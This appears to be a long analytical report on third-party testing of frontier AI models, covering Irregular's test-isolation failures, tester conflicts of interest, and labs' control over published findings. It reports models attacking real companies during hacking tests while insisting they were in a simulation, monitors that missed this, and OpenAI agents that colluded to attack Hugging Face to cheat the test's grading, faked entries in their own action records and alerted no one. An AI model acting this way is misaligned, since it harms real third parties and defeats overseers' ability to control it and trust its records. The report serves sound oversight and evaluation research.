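Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew this was false. It attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding suggests that they had different ideas of how the test should work, whereas a misconfiguration suggests that they agreed but someone set it up wrongly.

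Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, combined the two explanations in November. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says there was a misunderstanding because the isolation had not been set up as intended, and he blames human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg, he has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular misread a clear request or Anthropic made an unclear one.

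Using a real company's name in the test was a separate mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says its engineers normally check whether an invented name belongs to a real company, but missed this one because the real domain was not widely known. It adds that new domains can appear after a test has been written, and proposes checking names before every run. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are different causes and that Irregular doesn't say which applied. If the domain already existed and staff overlooked it, repeating the same check would do little to help.

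Irregular also says that the whole issue came from a single test scenario. That fits OpenAI's incident, the Opus 4.7 incident and at least one of Google's, which all involved a name that matched a real one. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each came from a different scenario. Anthropic's cases all involved the open network, so the fault was probably wider than Irregular describes.

Irregular built the environments and chose the name, so it bears most of the responsibility for the gap in isolation. Anthropic also contributed, because it did not specify in its prompts which systems Claude could attack and had not checked the isolation it relied on. In its July statement, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

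The models' behaviour also mattered, and Irregular and Anthropic disagree about it. Irregular argues that the incident it examined reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a good point about ability, but it has little bearing on whether a model should have gone ahead. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation.

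Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, varying the evidence that its surroundings were real. Stronger evidence did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The same mistake by a vendor can therefore do much more harm with one model than with another.

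These re-runs also make it less reassuring that the research model stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it kept attacking in most cases, so the stop may have been luck. Google's claim about Gemini rests on three stops, which is better evidence than one stop, but three is still a small number.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular gives several reasons why the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of expected attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. And labs typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

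Anthropic's figures support the first point. Its initial review found six offending runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500. The runs in its four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a tester working to Irregular's usual deadline would have had little time to read them.

All this explains why nobody saw the attacks, but not why nobody saw the open connection. A tester can check for an open connection before the exercise starts by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this sort of thing a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

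Live monitoring could have caught what that check missed. Anthropic admits that it watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says its biggest gap was in tests run by outsiders. Irregular had the network logs, and Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Each may have assumed the other was watching, though neither has said so.

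The UK institute's test shows that faster detection was possible. The test began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic also needed only a day to find its first three incidents once it knew what to look for.

Automated review also has limits. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because they too accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. A newer monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

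### The halt and the new conditions

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these conditions, which apply to every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards.

By default, testers must now run hacking tests in a hardened environment that connects only to the model, and they must verify this before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They must also confirm that the task can be solved. In two of the first three incidents, Claude had looked elsewhere after failing to reach its fictional target.

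The instructions to the model have changed too. They must list what it may and may not attack, and tell it not to use the internet instead of saying that there is no internet. That instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, when a model told there was no internet would have reason to treat real systems as fake. Finally, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, and any breach of the rules must end the run and alert a person.

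OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests, but its August statement included no specific requirements. Google told the three companies what had happened and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It is also expanding manual review of what models do and has promised a white paper on safe testing. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had cut off internet access entirely until it had a new way to contain models. Lahav called the repair "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. If so, it is harder to understand why the fault lasted from at least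 January to July.

A model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers use the internet to find tools and information about their targets. Both Lahav and the UK institute have argued for controlled internet access in some tests. Anthropic is open to this, but wants to work out with the tester beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. That condition is sensible, but it gives the lab more say over how an outsider designs its test.

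### One supplier, four labs

Because four competing labs relied on Irregular, its mistake became a problem for all of them. None could have avoided it by improving its own test environments, as OpenAI has done since the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web argues that the real risk was concentrating testing in one small company, not the misconfiguration. This goes too far, since the misconfiguration would have hurt outsiders even if Anthropic had been Irregular's only client.

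A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to alert OpenAI within two days. If the labs had used four separate vendors, each lab would have had to find its own problem, and some might not have found it yet. This advantage exists only if the vendor is willing and able to trace a fault across all its clients.

SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts let a client ask, months later, whether a faulty configuration affected its tests, and that every evaluation leave the records needed to answer. Such records might have shortened Anthropic's search and revealed the January incident sooner.

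They could also help a lab decide which scores to trust. An open connection may raise a model's score by giving it information it shouldn't have, or lower it by leading the model to spend hours on the wrong target. Neither Anthropic in its July statement nor OpenAI in its August one discussed whether the results of the affected tests were still valid.

Irregular is difficult to replace. Three outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, and two of them, Irregular and the UK institute, had to stop tests within days of each other in late July. Irregular was still the only outside hacking tester named in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five weeks after learning of the website break-in. Anthropic has also said it looks forward to more joint work with the firm. The labs may have judged that the fault was easy to fix and that Irregular would now be especially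 careful. But they also had few alternatives, and a vendor with few competitors can keep a client after a failure that might have driven the client away in a more crowded market.

### Competence and independence

The case is strong evidence of a lapse in competence at Irregular, which specialises in hacking but left test networks open for months and learned of the break-ins from a client. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the firm's measurements, because a tester can design hard challenges well and still fail to contain the model that attempts them.

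The problem is not evidence that Irregular adjusted its findings to please the labs that pay it. No public account suggests that it hid a dangerous ability or softened a score. A more independent tester might not have avoided the problem either. The UK institute takes no fees from labs, and models in its test still acted against real people and services. The institute caught them much sooner because it had better monitoring, which depends on skill and resources.

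Irregular's handling of the disclosures bears on its independence in a small way. In early August it refused to tell The Record whether any other clients had been affected, although by its later account it had already told every affected lab, including Google. Its report that month gave no total for the incidents, and Irregular said it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment until several weeks later. Readers in August therefore had good reason to believe that only three labs were involved, though Irregular may have had a contractual duty to keep quiet.

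## Which conflicts of interest arise, and do they change findings?

A tester has a conflict of interest when it has a reason to prefer one result whether or not that result is true. Irregular's open test networks were a different problem, a failure of competence. A tester with a conflict can affect the findings without lying, by trying fewer attacks, stopping sooner or describing a worrying result mildly, and its staff may believe they are being fair.

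No study appears to have established whether payment biases AI safety tests. The best evidence comes from other industries, especially an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Their reports became much more accurate when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them and other people checked their work.

### How a lab can influence a tester

A paid tester may soften its report in the hope of another contract. A lab can switch vendors without giving a reason, so a vendor that writes a damaging report may never learn whether the report was the reason it lost the next contract. This conflict mainly affects vendors, but it also affects nonprofits that charge labs, such as FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests models and sets out its rules in *We are committed to transparency*.

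Labs also control access to their next models, which gives them leverage even over testers who take no money from them. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of labs' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A nonprofit that raises money to examine unreleased models would struggle to justify its funding to donors if labs stopped providing them. Labs can also exclude government testers, as Anthropic did when it left UK AISI out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

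A tester that sells other products or services to the lab has a conflict of interest that can bias its findings in either direction. A firm that sells protection against attacks gains when its tests find weaknesses, so it may exaggerate them. Once the lab has bought the protection, the firm gains if its next test shows that the protection works.

Accenture's position is more awkward because its Faculty staff are to test Anthropic's safeguards while another part of the business works with Anthropic to get companies to adopt the lab's AI tools. A bad report from Faculty could make those tools harder to sell. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it, and Anthropic did not respond.

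A tester who owns shares in a lab has a financial stake in it even without a contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some testers will have come from AI companies, and that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. These testers would lose money if their report lowered the lab's value. A vendor's owners may also hope that a lab will buy the company, as OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo. Nonprofits have no owners who could profit from a takeover, but their staff and donors can hold shares in labs.

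People also move between labs and testers of every kind. An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab has a reason not to annoy it, and one who has just left a lab may be too kind to former colleagues, or too harsh if they parted badly. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently joined METR.

These personal contacts can help testers too, because lab staff may tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, testers will depend more on what the lab officially chooses to show them.

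### What a harsh report could cost

An invented example shows how large the financial pressure could be. Suppose a vendor earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one lab. The chance that the lab will drop the vendor is normally 5%, but rises to 25% after a harsh report. The report therefore has an expected cost of $800,000 a year (20% of $4 million).

The table changes who pays and how much, while keeping the same 20-point increase wherever the lab can still cost the tester money.

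| Invented arrangement | Income the lab could take away | Expected yearly cost of a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pays $4 million of the $10 million | $4 million | $800,000 |
| Ten clients pay $1 million each | $1 million | $200,000 |
| A central fund pays, and the lab must admit the tester | Nothing | Nothing |
| A central fund pays $4 million for completed tests, but the lab can refuse the tester | $4 million | $800,000 |

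In the last arrangement, the lab pays the tester nothing but has as much financial influence as in the first. Changing who pays therefore helps much less if the lab can still deny access to a tester it dislikes. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the testers, but the labs would still need to give those testers access.

The calculation leaves out other labs, which may hear about a harsh report. If they provide another $3 million of the vendor's income, and the risk of losing it rises by 10 percentage points, the expected cost grows from $800,000 to $1.1 million. But these figures are revenue, and a vendor that loses a client can cut some of its spending, so the loss in profit would be smaller.

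FAR.AI limits this pressure by capping its income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its revenue. If it earned $10 million, at most $1 million could come from labs, and the same 20-point risk of losing that income would mean an expected loss of at most $200,000. A firm that does little except test frontier models could not adopt such a cap without changing its main business.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

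In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

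The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment beginning in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, about half of which were randomly assigned to new rules.

Under these rules, the research team assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, while factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fund also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

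Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low ones would have.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Duflo and colleagues think the factories did this because they expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports.

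Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the new rules with its own work under the old ones. The new rules therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing the payer, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The old price often didn't cover the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. Paying enough for a proper audit may have mattered a great deal. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors known to be lenient would attract business despite the checks.

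### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A vendor that tests a frontier model is in a similar position to the old Gujarat auditors. The lab chooses it, usually pays it and sees its findings first. Some testers also lack the resources, often the time, to do the job properly. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

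Bias among testers would be harder to detect in AI than in pollution auditing. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team can return to the same pipe and repeat the measurement. A second AI tester would need the same checkpoint, the same access and enough computing to repeat the work. Even then, the two might disagree for reasons other than bias, such as how hard each had tested the model.

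AI labs may currently have less reason to pressure testers than the Gujarat factories did. The regulator there could order a factory to close or have its electricity cut off, whereas a lab can publish an unfavourable result and still release the model, as OpenAI did with UK AISI's findings on Astra. The pressure would probably grow if a law or an insurer made a release depend on the tester's verdict.

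The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could audit any eligible factory, so they were easy to assign at random. For some AI risks there are only one or two vendors, and a biology specialist randomly assigned to a hacking test would be useless. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The experiment is good evidence that professionals will misreport when their clients choose and pay them and nobody checks their work, but it doesn't measure how often AI testers do so.

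### Accountants and credit ratings

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

The Enron case is closer to Accenture's situation, since Accenture has other business with the lab it will test, than to that of a vendor that only runs tests. It is also a single case, remembered because it went so badly, so it can't show how often fees for other services influence an audit. After Enron collapsed, American lawmakers put auditors under an oversight body and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audited, but companies continued to pay for their own audits. In 2013, Duflo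 and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Accountants have a large advantage over AI testers because they can inspect a company's private records. Brundage and colleagues say that even the best outside assessments of AI do not yet draw extensively on non-public information. An AI tester with no conflict of interest could therefore miss things that an equally independent accountant would find.

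Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged investments built from bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

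Researchers could apply the second study's design to AI by giving the same model to two testers, only one of which has the lab as a client, but both would have to measure the same thing. A difference between Irregular's and UK AISI's hacking scores for GPT-5.5, for example, would be weak evidence about the effect of payment because each uses its own tasks. Credit ratings can also eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay, while the failures that AI testers look for may be so rare that nobody discovers an overly mild report for years.

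### A dispute over an AI leaderboard

The closest evidence from AI itself concerns LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by popularity. Users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, researchers from several universities and Cohere, an AI developer, accused the site of favouring the biggest companies.

They said that large developers could test many versions privately and withdraw the low scores. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before release, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field*. Choosing the best of 27 scores can make a model look better than it is. If all versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still be about two standard deviations above the average.

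The researchers also analysed more than 2.8 million votes. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. Together, 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7%. More data about what voters like can help a company train a model to win votes.

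LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly, listed what it considered factual errors in the study, and said its policy on private testing had long been public. Cohere, which helped produce the study, also had a conflict of interest because it competes with the companies that the study says benefited.

The study identifies a way for results to mislead even if every vote is honest, though it doesn't show that anyone paid for a better ranking. Users' preferences don't measure safety, but a lab could create the same distortion by giving safety testers several checkpoints and publishing only the best result.

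### The case against the nonprofits

Some critics object even to evaluators that refuse labs' money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group that publishes the AEF-1 standard. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help set up the evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI.

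Some people at evaluators have also worked with other evaluators, labs or funders. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a funder that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement around oil companies. He used AI extensively to make his map of these connections and invites corrections, so individual links deserve checking.

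Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading labs. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended, which answers the concern that he was on the board during it. There could also have been a conflict if his appointment was already planned, but there is no public evidence that it was under discussion at the time.

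Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same rules applied. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

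These criticisms combine two possible and opposing biases. Friendship with lab employees or hopes of a job could make an evaluator too lenient. A belief that AI may cause a catastrophe, or donors who share that belief, could make it too quick to see danger. These biases don't cancel out, because an organisation might exaggerate how likely a model is to escape human control and still trust its friends' assurances about how well the lab would respond.

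Shared funders may also influence which risks testers study. If most of the money comes from people who worry about losing control of AI and about biological weapons, testers may do less work on discrimination or fraud, even if each report is honest.

METR's replies are strongest on money, since it refuses fees from labs and gifts from their staff. The funders it lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Longview's pooled fund. This group is broader than the criticism might suggest, but the list omits amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one donor.

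The main reply to concerns about personal ties is that the field is small. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. The field's size is a fair reason to hire former lab staff, but a weaker reason to let someone assess a close friend's employer, because a colleague without that tie could often do the job.

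None of these critics shows that a personal or financial tie changed a particular finding. Bak-Coleman says he is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it, not about any individual's intentions. Some findings have been inconvenient for labs, including Apollo's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4 and METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. But these examples don't rule out that testers were gentler in cases the public never heard about.

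### What the testers' own rules cover

Testers have published rules to reduce these conflicts. The table compares three organisations' policies with the terms Transluce announced in November 2026 for its six-week pilot at OpenAI.

| Tester | Payment from labs | Other help from labs | Main rule on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Model access and free tokens | METR discloses any conflicts it cannot remove |
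| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI | None | Computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves the staff |
| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical, up to 10% of total revenue | Not stated | Leadership approves each project |
| Apollo Research | Generally market rates, never dependent on the result | Not stated | Staff with a financial interest in a lab do not test it |

METR's policy sets the most demanding test. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test can cover friendships and past jobs, which a ban on payments would miss. However, METR itself decides what an outsider would think. Bak-Coleman also quotes the test to argue that the field would fail it.

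Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen the evaluators for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary because outsiders will see confidential systems. But OpenAI has little reason to reject someone who is biased in its favour, and it could use the screening to reject a critic. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see at least some of the limits on its work.

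FAR.AI believes it should charge labs on principle, because a charity that tested for free would be subsidising private companies. It will also disclose what share of its revenue comes from for-profit developers, so that readers can judge how much it depends on them.

Under AEF-1, evaluators answer a common set of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these questions leave large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also considers the standard too lenient about family and friends, and notes that it requires disclosure when a competitor owns the tester but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the tester.

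Better questions could fix most of these gaps, since evaluators could easily be required to report a job offer or a donor's shares. But every tester that wants to examine the next model depends on the lab for access, a conflict Bak-Coleman also raises, and disclosing it doesn't reduce the lab's power.

### The vendors' defence

Vendors can argue that concern for their reputation keeps their findings honest. If customers learned that a vendor had softened a report, its other reports would lose value too. In the invented example, softening the report saves the firm an expected $800,000. If exposure would cost it a year's revenue of $10 million, honesty would be the better financial choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 8%.

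The chance that outsiders will catch a biased finding may be small in AI, because they can rarely repeat a test on the same checkpoint. Arthur Andersen had many clients and a famous name to protect, but that did not prevent its audit failures. Reputation makes a tester more honest only if its customers value accuracy. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency brought auditors business, because the factories that hired them wanted favourable reports.

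Having many clients is a better defence, because the vendor loses less if any one lab drops it. A bank that hires a vendor to test the bank's AI systems also wants to know about real faults, since it will suffer if they go unnoticed. Vendors can also argue that fees let them compete for expert staff, without whom even a tester with no conflicts might miss the problem.

A hidden weakness could lead to an expensive accident, so a lab may welcome a harsh report that only its own staff will read. It has much less reason to want customers and regulators to read the same report. A vendor paid by the lab is therefore probably more likely to soften what it publishes than what it tells the lab.

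## Who decides what a tester may publish?

A lab usually has some control over what outside testers publish about an unreleased model, because the testers accept its terms in exchange for access. Some terms only let the lab correct mistakes or protect secrets, while others let it block a whole report. In autumn 2026, labs and testers were negotiating which of these powers a lab should have.

### What each contract term permits

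Most restrictions begin with a confidentiality clause, which forbids the tester to reveal what it learns from the lab unless the lab agrees. Its effect depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition covers only certain secrets, such as training methods, the tester can publish most of its results, but if it covers everything unreleased models produce, as one of OpenAI's sample clauses does, the tester needs the lab's consent to publish almost any finding.

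| Term | What the lab can do | What the tester can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbid disclosure of anything the contract classes as confidential | Publish whatever falls outside the definition |
| Review for accuracy | Read the draft and point out errors | Reject the lab's corrections |
| Redaction | Remove particular facts | Publish the rest, and sometimes say that something is missing |
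| Approval of the full text | Refuse publication or demand changes to any part | Refuse the changes, and publish nothing |
| Publication delay | Hold the report back for an agreed time | Publish it unchanged afterwards |

Review for accuracy is the mildest of these restrictions, and it can improve a report, since the lab's staff may notice that the tester has misread a log. It also gives the lab time to prepare its reply. A delay is reasonable while a software company repairs a flaw a tester has found. But labs replace their models every few months, so after a long delay the report may describe a model few people still use.

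Redaction is harder to judge, because removing a few words can weaken the evidence for a conclusion. Suppose a tester writes, "The monitor caught 9 of 60 planted attacks, so the lab should not rely on it." The lab treats the figures as confidential, and the published version reads, "The monitor caught [redacted] planted attacks, so the lab should not rely on it." The tester's conclusion is unchanged, but readers can't tell whether the monitor missed most of the attacks or only a few, and the lab can dismiss the conclusion as one firm's opinion.

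If a lab may redact anything that isn't already public, it has nearly as much power as if it had to approve the full text, because nearly everything a tester learns inside a lab is non-public.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters did not report a similar change in OpenAI's talks.

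The labs said they worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to a rival. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Reuters also saw a type of contract that labs already use with some testing firms. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the lab's consent. This restriction is narrower than a right to approve every sentence, but how much narrower depends on what the contract counts as confidential.

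Both companies disputed parts of the account. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other.

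Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks. But Anthropic's answer confirms that it wanted approval rights over at least some evaluators, a month after Amodei spoke against editorial control. OpenAI's answer doesn't rule out very broad redaction.

Anthropic has a fair point that a new firm may not recognise which details are sensitive, but review and redaction would deal with that problem without requiring approval of the whole report. Requiring approval would also make it hard for a new firm to earn a reputation for independence, because readers would know that Anthropic had approved everything the firm published. New firms, which face this stricter rule, are also the least able to resist it, because they are less able than established testers to embarrass a lab by publicly refusing its terms.

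Anthropic chose Faculty, an Accenture business, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic said the two companies were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Reuters does not report which terms apply to Faculty. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but it doesn't bind the labs. Also in September, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how to conduct it, so it doesn't settle what testers may publish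 either.

### The outside report on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic grading worked so that they could cheat.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was a METR contractor at the time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) identifies Greenblatt as Redwood Research's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

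The three published their findings on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed at the start to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work. This was a concession, because OpenAI's sample contracts make their terms confidential. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

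OpenAI used this power to limit the public report to 30 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, while the team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. The team paraphrased some of the excerpts left out and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts (the records of what each agent thought and did), part of one agent's name, and details of how the team had corrected for gaps in the records. It said it did this to protect intellectual property.

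One of these cuts had the same effect as the one in the invented sentence. Resetting an agent's workspace erased part of that agent's record. The team first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the record of what the agents did after finding the message board, but considered this too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure. The redaction matters little here because the loss is small either way and a separate check gave a similar result, but if the number were more important, readers would have to take the correction on trust.

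OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. This is a more serious loss, because readers need to know whether OpenAI trained other models similarly to judge whether those models might behave the same way.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the authors changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They state on the first page that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement reflects the authors' own judgement of what was important, so it is more useful than a lab's assurance.

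OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The extra weeks improved the report. On 7 August, the team submitted a version based on about 285 transcripts, with a warning that these probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and offered a much fuller set of transcripts. From these, the team learned that some agents had successfully faked entries in the records of their own actions. OpenAI may also have been more willing to supply the data because the public report would otherwise have listed what was missing.

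The authors acknowledge that two concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR depends on good working relationships with labs, and they worried that a report too painful for OpenAI would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They say they stand by their claims and conclusions, but they don't identify the passages affected. Their admission is some of the best direct evidence that a lab can influence a tester's report without paying for it.

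The influence had limits. OpenAI still published two findings that must have been unwelcome to it. The authors reported that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and carried on, and that they had found no agent that tried to alert a person.

OpenAI had more influence over which questions the team could ask. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own inquiry, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded three topics that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, including how the behaviour arose in training. A notice about redactions can't cover these gaps, because there were no findings to redact. The team's report does list the exclusions.

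Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. The team found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

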